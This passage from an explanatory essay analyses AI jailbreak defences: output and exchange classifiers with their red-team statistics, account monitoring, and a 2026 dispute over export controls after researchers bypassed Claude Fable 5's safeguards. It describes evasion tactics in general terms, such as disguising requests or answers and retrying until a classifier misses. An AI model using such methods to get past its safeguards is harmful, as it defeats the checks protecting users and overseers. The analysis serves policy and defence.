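A classifier can check the model's output and block harmful text before the user sees it. If the classifier always blocks a particular reply, the system as a whole has zero probability of producing it, whatever probability the model assigns it. The elicitation claim's premise that the reply has a nonzero probability is then false.

Some harmful replies will still get through. If h(s) is the probability that the model writes something harmful after the prompt s, and m(s) is the share of those replies that the classifier misses, then

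probability that the user sees a harmful reply = h(s) × m(s)

If m(s) never exceeded 0.1%, no prompt could make a harmful reply more than 0.1% likely, even if the user completely controlled the model. The strong form would then be true of the model but not of the whole system. Tests do not establish that limit, because they measure how often the classifier fails on the prompts that testers try, while an attacker looks for a prompt on which it fails most of the time. Ball and colleagues prove that no single filtering method can exclude such prompts for every possible model.

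Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Its developers trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", which describes what content to allow and what to block. The system refused 0.38% of real traffic and required 23% more computation.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could evade the earlier system by disguising either the request or the answer. They replaced the prompt classifier with an "exchange classifier", which judges the reply together with the prompt. To reduce computation, they then added a first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to a better classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers the model has already computed while writing, and it passes on about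 5.5% of traffic.

Testers tried to make each system answer eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a serious vulnerability when a single attack got more than five answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
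| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Adding the probe clearly saves computation, but it is unclear how much it improves security. At the rate for the two-stage system without a probe, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. The testers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Paid testers had found no such jailbreak for the earlier two-stage system either, but experts outside the test programme found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

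An attack that gets past the classifiers may make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises that lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2%, one to 49% and the other to 32.3%. This loss is not a reliable safeguard, because the best jailbreak OpenAI found for GPT-5.6 hardly affected the model's ability.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one exchange in 2,000, which would mean 1.25 million refusals a day for a service that receives 2.5 billion prompts a day. With a lower threshold, the classifier would catch more attacks but also refuse more harmless requests.

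### Checking identities and monitoring accounts

Monitoring lets a company penalize failed attempts. Suppose the company detects each attempted jailbreak with probability 10% and then closes the account. An attacker who needs 1,000 attempts will lose about 100 accounts. If opening an account takes only an email address, this is a nuisance. If it requires a verified identity or a contract, the losses could end the attack. Monitoring doesn't change the probability that a given prompt works, so the elicitation claim does not apply to monitoring.

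Companies can also give some users more access than others. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It released Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive security work.

These measures require users to give up some privacy. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks and respond to them. Monitoring may also detect an attack only after the attacker has the answer, which is too late if one answer is enough to cause harm.

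### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards by prompting, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI companies to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality.

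The administration gave national security as its reason for the export controls. Fortune (2026) reported that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak and misuse the models. Officials differed on what would resolve the problem. In Axios' *Scoop*, one said that Anthropic had declined to delay the release, and that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. According to ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak and that the controls were meant to make it do so. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cited a senior official who blamed the company's response to the concerns.

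Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. No tester had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of work. Anthropic argued that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

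Poireault's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that 54 outside security experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls on Anthropic's models. They acknowledged that the models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but argued that other models had equivalent abilities and that the ban mainly hurt defenders. The signatories included vendors and heads of corporate security, who had their own reasons to want the models back. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported her view that the prompts supported defensive work and did not involve mass exploitation. She found the bypass easy, as Kahn reported, but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

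Later tests supported the view that this bypass added little. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. These were the company's own tests, though they agree with what the outside experts had argued. They do not settle the government's broader concern, because Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, and a different bypass might expose abilities that other models lack.

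The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company admits that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

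The 99% figure applies to one known technique and does not show how well the classifier would handle a new one. Even with the known technique, an attacker could keep trying until one attempt got through. Anthropic says the replies that get through may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

### Do the theorems show that perfect guardrails are impossible?

Anthropic argued during the dispute that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that claim, but by December 2025 AISI, which has no such interest, had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

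The theorems support the claim much less directly. The mixture theorem applies only if the model contains a component that stays ill-behaved, and nobody has shown that Fable 5 does. It also covers only the model, whereas the government was judging a system that also included classifiers and monitoring. A program that refuses every request has no jailbreak, so any proof that jailbreaks are unavoidable has to concern systems that remain useful, and no existing theorem covers such systems in general.

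Results about search support a weaker claim that matters more for regulation. No known method can check every prompt a real model might receive, so a developer could have a model with no jailbreaks and be unable to prove it. A rule requiring such proof would keep even that model off the market.

Amazon's finding also raised the question of what counts as harmful, which the theorems leave open. Programmers and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. If a regulator counts finding any flaw as harmful, every competent programming assistant can be jailbroken with a very short prompt, and no theorem is needed to show it. If the regulator counts only help that other available tools cannot give, then on Anthropic's evidence Amazon did not find a harmful jailbreak. The mixture theorem assumes an answer to this question in its score B, which is fixed before the proof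 begins.

### No such prompt, or no cheap and serious one?

A standard that no prompt can bring out harmful output is simple to state, and one example shows that a model fails it. It also does not depend on estimating an attacker's budget. But under it, a trivial bypass counts the same as a catastrophic one, and developers have a reason to block many more harmless requests. Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" for obstructing the people who repair software.

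Anthropic's classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. In the same way, an office that wanted to prevent insulting letters might also block sarcastic ones. A prompt that produced a sarcastic letter would get past the filter without producing an insult. Anthropic says the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 similarly got past its classifiers without producing the harmful output the classifiers are meant to prevent.

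Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others can find it. A regulator has reason to check the ratings independently, because the companies helping to write the scale would have jailbreaks of their own products rated on it.

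Amazon's jailbreak shows how much a severity rating depends on the way the four criteria are combined. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak added almost no ability and helped with a narrow range of tasks, so its first two scores would be low. But it took little skill, and press reports soon made it widely known, so the other two would be high. Adding the scores would rate it as moderately severe, while multiplying them would rate it as almost harmless. The published proposal didn't specify which method to use.

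A standard based on cost also has problems. Testers can measure only the price of the cheapest attack they found, and the right threshold depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal might pay $14,000 for a way into a bank, though hardly anyone would pay that much for a rude letter. Where a single success would be disastrous, even a high price may be too low, and a company might reasonably restrict the model to vetted users or withhold it. A rating also needs revision once someone publishes the jailbreak.
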